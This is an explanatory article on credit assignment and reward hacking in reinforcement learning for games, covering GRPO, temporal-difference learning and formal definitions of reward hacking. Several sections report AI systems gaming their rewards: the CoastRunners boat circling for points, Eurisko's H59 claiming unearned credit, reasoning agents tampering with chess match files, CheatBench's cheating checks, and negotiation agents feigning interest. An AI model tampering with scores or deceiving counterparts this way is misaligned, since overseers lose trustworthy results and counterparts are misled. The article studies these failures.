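# Credit assignment and reward hacking in multi-step strategic games

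## Games as learning problems and the credit assignment problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward in future. Researchers have tested it on games since the checkers programs of the 1950s because the rules are exact and the results are clear. In most games the reward comes only at the end, so the program must work out how much each earlier decision contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem. Games can also lead to reward hacking, in which designers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as a running score or another program's rating of the play, and the program learns to increase it without doing what they intended. Designers usually deal with a late reward by adding earlier ones, but each added reward can also be hacked.

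### The vocabulary on a small board

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to do every sum by hand. Suppose a game has reached this position, with crosses to move and three squares empty:

```
X  X  a
O  O  b
X  c  O
```

The position and the player to move, here crosses, together make up a *state*. The three empty squares are the available *actions*. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In this example, both players pick an empty square at random. The *terminal reward* comes only when the game ends and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

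*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines the *return* from any point as the sum of rewards from there to the end. If the only reward comes at the end of the game, the return is the game's result. The definition also allows a *discount*, a factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.95, a win ten moves away counts for 0.60 of a win now.

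Playing *a* completes the top row and wins, for a return of 1. Playing *b* blocks the middle row. Noughts then choose between two squares at random. Half the time they take *a* and the game is a draw, and half the time they leave *a* open and crosses win, so the expected return is 0.5. Playing *c* blocks nothing. Half the time noughts complete the middle row, and otherwise the game is a draw, so the expected return is −0.5.

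The *value function* gives the expected return from a state, which here is the average of 1, 0.5 and −0.5, or about 0.33. The *advantage* of an action is its expected return minus the state's value, which is +0.67 for *a*, +0.17 for *b* and −0.83 for *c*. These numbers depend on the policies as well as the board. Against an opponent who never misses, the expected return is 0 for *b* and −1 for *c*.

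In *self-play*, a learner plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) introduced the program AlphaGo in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They had the current policy play against a randomly chosen earlier version so that it would not overfit to its current play.

### When one side's gain is not the other's loss

Noughts and crosses, chess and Go are zero-sum games, meaning that the two players' rewards always add up to zero, so anything that harms one player helps the other. In a general-sum game, the total depends on how the game is played, so both sides can gain or both can end up with nothing. Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move their armies, combines cooperation and competition, because players need allies to advance but also compete with them for territory.

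Bargaining is the simplest general-sum case, and two bargaining games recur throughout the research on language-model agents.

One such game is haggling over a price. In the version used for training in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller discuss a real product from an online shop. The buyer has a private budget and the seller has a private cost. On each turn, a player writes hidden reasoning, a message to the other side, and one formal move: a buying offer, a selling offer, an acceptance, a rejection or an exit. The buyer's state consists of the dialogue so far, the budget, the list price and the product description.

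If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, any price from $30 to $50 leaves neither side worse off. Negotiators call this range the *zone of possible agreement*. The buyer's reward is the fraction of this range above the agreed price, so a deal at $35 earns (50 − 35)/20 = 0.75, a deal at $30 earns 1 and a deal at $50 earns 0. Running out of turns or walking away also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the episode ends with a reward of −1.

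Sometimes the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost, so there is no zone of possible agreement. The environment never lets the seller go below cost, so any deal would exceed the buyer's budget, and the best available result is to walk away with 0. When a zone exists, each dollar added to the price moves from the buyer to the seller, as in a zero-sum game. The whole game is general-sum because it can end without a deal.

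In the other game, from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Both players see the pool, but each has private values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the two cannot both score 10. The players exchange messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately enters the agreed division. If the two entries conflict, both score zero. The players may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

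Anna and Ben are dividing one book, two hats and three balls. Anna values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing; Ben values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the hats at nothing. Giving Anna the hats and Ben the balls earns them 6 points each. The book is the only item they both want, so a good deal ends 10–6 or 6–10. If Anna takes the book and the balls instead, the score is 4–0. Talking can therefore increase their combined score, unlike haggling over a price when the two sides are going to agree anyway.

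### Minsky's problem

Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem by that name in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961), using chess and checkers as examples. Such games have a definite criterion of success, but each win or loss follows a vast number of internal decisions, and the result alone does not show which decisions caused it. Pignatelli and colleagues collected six later definitions of the problem and found that all of them address Minsky's question.

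The obvious way to assign credit for a success is to divide it equally among the decisions that led to it. Minsky considered giving each decision in a million-decision task a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only if the decisions were nearly independent, and that the resulting programs were weak. He gave the example of Friedberg's machine, which learned to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. Each success strengthened every instruction separately, although instructions are useful only in combination. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky proposed defining success in a richer, more local sense so that a program could be reinforced for reaching subgoals, but this also introduces the problems of substitute rewards.

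Minsky's examples illustrate the problem of assigning credit over time, which is to work out which moves mattered. Assigning credit among players is a separate problem. Suppose crosses play *c* in the position above, noughts overlook their winning square, and the game is drawn. In another game, crosses play *b*, noughts defend correctly, and the result is also a draw. Both moves led to a return of 0 even though their advantages differ by a full point, because noughts made an error in the first game. In Diplomacy, the effects of a player's own moves can be confused with those of its allies' moves in the same way.

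When a game is played in language, credit must also be divided among the words of each message. A language model produces a message as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token is a separate choice. In "That is a fair starting point, but I can only do $35", the number probably affected the price more than the polite opening did. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats this as two nested questions: which turn was critical, and which tokens within it.

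Private information makes matters worse. A buyer who walks away has done the right thing if the seller's cost was above the budget, and has thrown away a deal if it was below. The transcripts of the two cases may be identical. Zhang gives a general proof of the point. Let a hidden coin toss determine which action the agent takes, and let the reward always come out as 1. Two quite different worlds fit those records equally well: in one the action raises the expected reward by a half, in the other it lowers it by a half. No method that sees only the text, the action and the result can tell them apart, however many records it has. (A trainer who knows both private limits, or can restart the game from the same point, is better off.)

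### How slowly a final result teaches

Game results are noisy even when no information is hidden. For example, in one position of an even game, the better of two moves might raise the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. A learner could test the moves by playing *n* games with each and comparing the win rates.

A single game with a win probability near one half has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The win rate over *n* games has a variance of 0.25/*n*, and the difference between two such rates has a variance of 0.5/*n*. Its standard error is therefore √(0.5/*n*). For the 5-point gap to equal two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for telling a real difference from luck, the standard error must be 0.025, so

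0.5/*n* = 0.025² = 0.000625, and *n* = 800.

Judging one decision this way takes 800 games with each move, or 1,600 in all. With that many games, the true gap only just reaches the threshold, so about half of such experiments would fall short of it. To pass four times in five, the learner needs about 1,600 games with each move. The number of games needed also grows with the square of the precision, so a move worth 1 percentage point needs 20,000 games with each move just to reach the threshold.

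Silver and colleagues put a typical game of chess at about 80 moves with 35 legal choices at each, and a game of Go at about 150 moves with 250 choices. Hardly any middle-game position comes up twice, so a program can rarely judge a move by averaging the results of games that reached the same position. It can still learn, because each game gives evidence about all of its moves, and the program doesn't need a separate set of games for each decision. A neural network can also apply what it has learned in one position to similar ones. Programs can also use a running estimate of who is winning in place of the final result. The strongest board-game programs were built this way, with value functions and search.

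### Equal credit in practice: the policy gradient and GRPO

The plain *policy gradient*, often called REINFORCE, ignores the question of which move mattered. The program plays a game to the end, notes the result *z*, and then adjusts the parameters θ of its policy π for every move it made:

change in θ ∝ *z* · ∂ log π(action | state) / ∂θ

The derivative points in the direction that makes the chosen move more likely. The program takes a small step in that direction for every move of a game it won (*z* = +1), including blunders, and a step in the opposite direction for every move of a game it lost (*z* = −1), including good moves.

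This works because the errors cancel over many games. Suppose the noughts-and-crosses policy keeps one adjustable score for each move and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. The average push on a move's score then equals its probability times its advantage: +0.22 for *a*, +0.06 for *b* and −0.28 for *c*. On average, the program adjusts the scores as if it had calculated the advantages, though it never does. The push from any single game is still noisy, with the same noise as in the 800-game calculation.

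AlphaGo's developers trained a policy this way, with the same *z* for every move of a game. The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the one it had started from. Without using search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program. Strong play is therefore possible with equal credit, though here reinforcement learning began with a network that had already learned to imitate expert moves from 30 million positions.

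Lewis and colleagues applied the policy gradient to dialogue, treating each token as an action. They modified it by subtracting the running average of past scores, so that a below-average deal counts against the words that led to it, and by multiplying the credit by 0.95 for each token back from the end of the conversation. The human dialogues they had collected averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or about 50 words, and at that length the opening word receives roughly 8% of the credit of the closing one. The discount distinguishes early words from late ones only by assuming that late ones matter more, though a strong opening offer may well have decided the deal.

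Most of the language-model work since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) or a relative of it. DeepSeek had introduced the method in its earlier work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO dispenses with a learned value function, which for a language model usually means a second network of similar size. Instead the current policy makes a group of *G* attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ receives the advantage

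Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then maximises the average, over all attempts and all their tokens, of

min[ ρ·Aᵢ , clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ] − β·KL.

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the attempt. The clip holds ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε, which removes the incentive to move ρ outside that range in one round. The last term is the KL penalty, which has weight β and grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference policy, usually the model before this training.

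Suppose the buyer in the haggling example, with a $50 budget and a seller's cost of $30, makes four attempts. Three end in deals at $35, $40 and $45, and the fourth ends in no deal, so the rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.375 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.28 gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The $45 deal was better for the buyer than no deal, but its advantage is negative because its reward is below the mean. Every token of the $35 dialogue receives the same +1.34, including any needless concession the buyer made along the way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes assigning one value to all the tokens of an attempt as a deliberate simplification. A variant of GRPO accepts separate scores for each step when they are available.

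Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. If three attempts end at $40 and one at $39, the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55, and the dialogue that saved the extra dollar gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the $35 deal got in the other group. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division to avoid bias. If all four attempts end in the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for problems that all or none of the attempts solve, only the KL term still acts on the model. Such groups use computing time but provide no training signal about the task. DAPO, another variant, discards tasks on which no attempt succeeds. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these refinements still rely mainly on the reward for the final outcome.

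Zhang judges a single shared advantage to be crude but serviceable for shorter outputs. The problem is greater for agents that use tools or converse over many turns. Their episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns and often exceed 100,000 tokens, and one wrong step at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct steps after it. Researchers have responded with turn-level credit, which gives each complete move or message its own learning signal.

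## What counts as reward hacking when the aim is to beat an opponent

Better credit assignment helps a program collect more of the reward its designer specified, even if that reward is only a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true reward*. The true reward is the number that would measure the designer's aim exactly. Reward hacking raises the proxy reward without serving that aim, and sometimes harms it.

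Reward hacking is hard to identify in competitive games because good players also mislead opponents, exploit their mistakes and find unexpected moves. Two formal definitions separate hacking from success once the true reward is known, but most disputes about hacking in games are over what the true reward was.

### Rewards that can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by the way they rank policies. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

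J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If this is not true of any two policies, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy that raises the proxy lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning just the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy instead gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the two rewards never rank any two of the eight fixed cleaning plans in opposite orders, because the kitchen is worth no more than either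 of the other rooms.

The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the whole house with probability 1/6 each day, and otherwise nothing, earns an average proxy reward of 2/6 = 0.33 and an average true reward of 3/6 = 0.5. Switching from the first plan to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

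The same construction works in general. Suppose two rewards never conflict and neither is constant. They share a best policy and a worst policy, and a program can play the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy π earns the same true reward as the mixture with λ = α and the same proxy reward as the mixture with λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α and β are equal for every π, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. (For the kitchen plan, α is 1/3 and β is 0, which gives the halfway value of one day in six.) Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

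A running score in a game is therefore almost always hackable with respect to winning, since an unhackable score would have to rank every policy exactly as winning does. Almost every running score has this flaw, so calling one hackable is a weak criticism. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, because training may never reach the bad policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that one cannot tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy is good or bad.

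### Policies that end up worse than where they started

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) wanted a definition of reward hacking that fits the cases people complain about. It should exclude absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and specify how bad a result must be to count as hacked. They do both with a *base policy*, such as typical human behavior or a language model before reinforcement learning.

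The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

r = average of [(proxy − mean proxy)/σ_proxy] × [(true − mean true)/σ_true] > 0,

where σ is the standard deviation under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy has

J_true(π) < J_true(base policy).

The proxy is hackable if at least one of the policies that maximise it falls below this line.

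The haggling game shows how the two definitions differ. The buyer's budget is again $50 and the seller's cost is $30, and the buyer's true reward is the fraction it keeps of the $20 difference. Suppose the designer trains the buyer on a simpler measure, the fraction of dialogues that end in a deal. The base policy produces four outcomes equally often: deals at $35, $40 and $45, and no deal. The true rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If each dialogue is treated as a single action, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.77, so the deal rate is a reasonable proxy for the true reward.

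| Buyer's policy | Proxy: share of dialogues ending in a deal | True reward: average share of the $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Always pays $48 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Always pays $42 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Insists on $35, succeeds 8 times in 10 | 0.8 | 0.60 |

A buyer that learns to always pay $48 has hacked the reward under both definitions. A buyer that learns to always pay $42 has not hacked it under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because this policy beats the base policy, even though insisting on $35 would earn 50% more. The $42 and $35 policies are still a hackable pair under Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore calls the base-policy definition the less strict of the two.

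Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward was the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under a base policy modelled on human driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When optimised for average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved quickly while the cars waiting on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380, whereas a policy trained directly on commuting time reached −930. In all five of their environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but optimising it pushed the true reward below the base policy's.

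The approach is harder to apply to a contest. A beginner sets such a low baseline that nearly any trained program will exceed it. The true reward also depends on the opponent, so a policy can pass against one and fail against another.

Some hacks leave the true reward unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising proxy combined with falling, independently measured performance as a working sign of trouble, but warns that an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy without affecting the quality of the work. A program that pads its score in a game it was going to win anyway does no harm under either formal definition, but it still gains reward for something that doesn't serve the designer.

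### Exploiting a weak opponent, and being exploitable

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The equilibrium policy, which no opponent can beat on average, is to play all three equally often, and it earns 0. Always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. If the designer wants the program to win as much as possible from this opponent, always playing paper is what the reward was meant to encourage.

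Poker researchers openly try to profit from opponents' habits. *A Survey on Game Theory Optimal Poker* (2024) describes Loki, a program that models its opponents from their play and adjusts its own play to exploit them. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a more recent program that won more than twice as much per hand as a baseline trained against a league of opponents, while staying close to equilibrium play. Without access to the record of earlier hands, the same trained policy won about half as much, which suggests that much of the gain came from what it learned about the opponent.

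Always playing paper has a cost, though. An opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game. *Exploitability* measures this risk in a two-player zero-sum game:

exploitability(π) = value of the game at equilibrium − return of π against its worst opponent.

In rock-paper-scissors, the worst-case payoff for always playing paper is −1, which is 1 below the game's value of 0. For the equilibrium policy, this gap is 0. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same trade-off between exploiting an opponent and limiting losses in poker, where the best response to one opponent can lose heavily if the model of that opponent is wrong. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) studies methods that profit from weak play while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average.

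A program can be exploitable without having hacked its reward. For instance, when specially trained attackers beat strong Go programs, the losing program chose its moves to win the game but failed.

### Partners, lucky moves and broken software

Some programs do well only with the partner they trained with. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this by training pairs of players separately under identical conditions and then swapping partners. In one simple game, players earned 30.44 on average with their own partner and 20.03 with a partner from another pair, a loss of 34.2%. Players in two other games had no such loss, presumably because those games required no coordination. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where self-play can produce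 conventions that a new partner doesn't understand.

The term "reward hacking" is more useful if reserved for a program that benefits from a fault in its training partner that no intended opponent would share. If the designer wanted a program that plays well with strangers, the score with a familiar partner is a proxy, and any overfitting to it could also count under a strict definition. But a private convention in Hanabi is usually a sensible way to play with a partner who knows it, and training with more varied partners would discourage it without changing the scoring.

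Misattributed credit can also leave a program with strange habits, such as blunders that the policy gradient strengthened because they occurred in won games. These habits come from faulty learning under a correct reward. One way to tell them from hacks is to stop the program from using the habit and measure its training reward again. The win rate will rise if the habit was a blunder, whereas the proxy reward will fall if it was a hack, because the hack was increasing it.

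A related failure is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy consistently pursues the wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a semi-formal definition from Di Langosco and colleagues, which requires goal-directed behavior that earns little true reward. This failure can happen even when the training reward was correct, for example if two goals called for the same behavior during training but different behavior afterwards.

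Faults in software and rules are the hardest cases to classify. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the environment lets an agent bypass the challenge through a bug or an omission. It describes the boundary as fuzzy, since the reward and the environment define the task together. Contests add a further complication because people wrote the rules for a purpose. The software may accept moves that break those rules, and even a legal move may defeat that purpose.

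### Whose intention, and what would settle it

Suppose a poker program bets $10 into a $10 pot with a hand that cannot win if the opponent calls. The bluff gains $10 when the opponent folds and loses $10 when the opponent calls, so it makes money on average if the opponent folds more than half the time. The bluff misleads the opponent, but it isn't reward hacking, because the designer wanted the program to win chips and the rules allow bluffing. The poker program Loki bluffed as part of its default strategy, even before it had learned anything about its opponents.

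Suppose one chess program gives up its queen, worth 9 points of material, to force checkmate, while another keeps its queen and draws. The second program scores higher on material but gets the worse result, so material is a hackable proxy for winning. The program that gave up its queen still did what its designer wanted, and the more worrying program is the other one, which kept its queen because it was trained to count pieces. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry, noting that a complicated policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward is less of a concern because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it.

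The most familiar example of reward hacking in a game comes from a boat race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

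The CoastRunners agent violated the intention of the researchers, who wanted a racer, but it is less clear whether it violated the aim of the game. DeepMind (2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward, one added to help the agent learn to finish quickly. According to OpenAI, the reward was the game's score, and the game did not directly reward progress around the course. A player who cared only about points could say that the agent played better than people do. The answer depends on what the benchmark was for, which OpenAI had already stated. If the researchers had recorded finishing position alongside the score, the results would have shown the gap between scoring well and racing well.

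Rewarding only wins would have stopped the boat's reward hacking, but an agent can also hack its way to wins. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin that ended in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One student entered a neural network trained by simulated evolution. Its move encoding let it choose squares extremely far away, and versions that did so at the start won many games because the opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

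The distant move was legal, and a forfeit counted as a win in the tournament, but the move defeated the purpose of the exercise, which was to play the game well. That was for the teacher to judge. A fair test would be to replay the match against the same opponents with their memory problem fixed. If the wins disappear, they came from the crash rather than the play. The same network would have been a success if the aim had been to find bugs in the other students' programs.

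Whether feigning interest in a negotiation counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted. In the earlier example, Anna and Ben divide a book, two hats and three balls, and Anna has no use for the balls while Ben has no use for the hats. Anna could pretend to want the balls, give them up with apparent reluctance and ask for the book in return. If this works, she scores 10 and Ben scores 6, instead of 6 and 10. Lewis and colleagues reported that their trained agents feigned interest in this way. Ben has reason to complain, but if the designer's only instruction was to score points, the agent did as instructed.

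A shop that uses the same agent with real customers probably also wants it to be honest. Points are then a proxy that leaves out honesty, so the feint is reward hacking. Writing a rule on false statements before training would settle most such disputes. Without one, people can only argue about what the designer would have said.

### Eurisko's fleets and its false credit

Both kinds of case occurred in one program more than forty years ago. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a program that searched for new concepts and new *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for guiding further search. One of its tasks was to design a fleet for a tournament of the war game Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on spaceships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules.

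The game's designers had concluded from a computer model that about 20 huge ships were best, and most players entered similar fleets. Eurisko began with a fleet like that, altered it, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and armed with many small missiles. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost about 15 ships and sank about 5, which left 81 against 15.

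Several of Eurisko's ideas depended on oddities in the rules. When a ship's crew was hit, their number fell to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. It also included in its fleet a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line while the rest withdrew for repairs, after which the fight would effectively start again.

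Eurisko's fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules to remove most of its tricks, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. Lenat accepts that the program discovered loopholes and few insights into naval warfare. He does not regard this as a failure, because his aim was to win the tournament. By that standard there was no reward hacking, though the same fleets would have been a clear case of it if he had wanted lessons for building real warships. The organisers did have a grievance, because they meant their game to model war, and they had the authority to address it by changing the rules for the following year.

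Eurisko's share of the credit for the victory is uncertain. By his own account, Lenat inspected the results roughly every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He attributed about 60% of the victory to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

The false credit arose elsewhere, in Eurisko's work on heuristics themselves. Each heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000, meant to reflect how useful it had been. One of the first that Eurisko created, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible value, 999. Lenat could not see why it scored so well, so he monitored it. He found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

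This was reward hacking through the credit assignment system. H59 gained credit from every valuable discovery, so its record looked better with more experience. A heuristic that happened to be running during a discovery might also receive undeserved credit, but its luck would tend to even out over time. Deleting H59 and checking whether the discoveries continued would have exposed the problem. Skalse and colleagues would class it as *reward tampering*, a special case of reward hacking in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward.

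Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

### Tampering with a chess match

Language-model agents can often access the files and programs around a game as well as the board. Bondarenko and colleagues reported in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) that reasoning models had tampered with a chess match. If an agent changes the recorded position or result, the record may show a win that did not happen on the board. Even if the agent was told only to win, the rules of chess define winning. Replaying the moves on a separate, trusted board would show whether the agent had actually won.

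*CheatBench* (2026) includes a related test with 30 chess positions and 20 Go positions. The agent starts from a favorable position against Stockfish or KataGo, two strong game-playing programs, but is told that its opponent is another model's agent. It has 60 minutes and may reset the game six times. The favorable positions make an honest win plausible, although the engine searches used to check them do not prove that one exists.

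A separate judge reviews the agent's actions and counts asking the opponent for help with moves, trying to get help from an outside engine, and directly changing the files of the game or the opponent. The file changes are easy to classify. Outside help is more debatable because the instructions do not explicitly forbid engines. A chess tournament would ban them, but someone who wanted the best move in a position would be glad if the agent used one. The stated purpose of *CheatBench* is to measure the agent's own play, so using moves from another source defeats that purpose. Still, an agent that was not told this has a better excuse than one that ignored a clear prohibition.

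## Crediting moves in board games through value estimates and search

A program with a value function can evaluate a move as soon as it has the next position. If the estimated chance of winning drops from 0.9 to 0.2 in one turn, something probably went wrong on that turn, even if the game lasts another fifty moves. But the estimate may be wrong, and a program that relies on it too heavily will learn to play for positions it overrates.

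### From one result to a credit for each move

Suppose a player makes four moves and loses. A win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and there are no draws. Just before each move, the player's value function estimates the chance of winning, and the four estimates are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The change from one estimate to the next therefore covers both the player's move and the opponent's reply.

The program has to learn these estimates from games. The simplest way is to use the final result *z* as the target for every position in the game, which researchers call a *Monte Carlo* target. After each game, the program moves every estimate part of the way towards it:

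V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[z − V(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the position before move *t* and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1, the lost game lowers the four estimates to 0.45, 0.54, 0.81 and 0.18.

*Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, uses the next estimate as the target instead of waiting for the result. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

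The reward on that turn is rₜ, and γ is the discount. With only a terminal reward and no discount (γ = 1), the error is the change in the estimate, except on the last move, where it is the result minus the estimate. The four errors are +0.1, +0.3, −0.7 and −0.2. At the same learning rate, the new estimates are 0.51, 0.63, 0.83 and 0.18. The first two rose even though the game was lost, because the positions that followed them had higher estimates. If the same positions recur in later games, the lower estimate for the third will pull down the second, and then the first.

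Judging a move by a value estimate, without waiting for the final result, reduces noise. In the earlier example, a learner needed 800 games with each of two moves to compare them by their final results. Suppose it instead compares value estimates one turn after the move, and these vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 0.1. The same calculation then gives 2 × 0.1²/*n* = 0.025², so the learner needs *n* = 32 games with each move. This only works if the estimates are right on average.

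### Blending short and long views

A program can also wait for a few turns and then consult the estimate. Adding up the errors over *k* turns gives a *k*-step estimate of a move's advantage:

Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁

The intermediate estimates cancel in this sum, leaving the reward over those turns plus the final estimate minus the initial estimate.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average these estimates for every *k*, giving the *k*-step one a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

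Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

A program can compute this backwards from the end of the game, because Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁. With λ = 0.9, the last move in the example gets −0.2. The third gets −0.7 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.88, the second gets 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.88) = −0.49, and the first gets 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.49) = −0.34.

| Move | Estimate before it | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.9 | Credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
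| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.34 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.49 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.88 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0, each move's credit is its own temporal-difference error. At λ = 1, it is the final result minus the estimate before the move, so all four moves get some of the blame for the loss. An older method, TD(λ), uses the same blend to update the value function. At λ = 0.9, its target for each position is the estimate plus the move's credit, which gives targets of 0.16, 0.11, 0.02 and 0.

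Schulman and colleagues developed their version for simulated robots learning to run and stand up. They point out that lowering either λ or γ reduces noise, but each introduces a different error. A discount γ below 1 distorts the credit even if the value function is perfect, whereas a λ below 1 distorts it only if the value function is inaccurate. They also show that temporal-difference errors are rewards shaped with the value function as the potential.

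### When the estimate is wrong

If the 0.9 was an overestimate and the player's real chance of winning from the third position was 0.2, then the second move was the blunder. It lowered the chance from 0.6 to 0.2, and the third move did not change it.

| Move | λ = 0: given / correct | λ = 0.9: given / correct | λ = 1: given / correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 / +0.1 | −0.34 / −0.41 | −0.5 / −0.5 |
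| 2 | +0.3 / −0.4 | −0.49 / −0.56 | −0.6 / −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.7 / 0 | −0.88 / −0.18 | −0.9 / −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 / −0.2 | −0.2 / −0.2 | −0.2 / −0.2 |

The third move gets too little credit at every setting of λ because the program measures it against an estimate that was 0.7 too high. This does limited damage, because any other move from that position would also lose 0.7 of credit. Subtracting the same amount from every move has no effect on average. The moves' probabilities must still add up to 1, so the program cannot make them all less likely at once.

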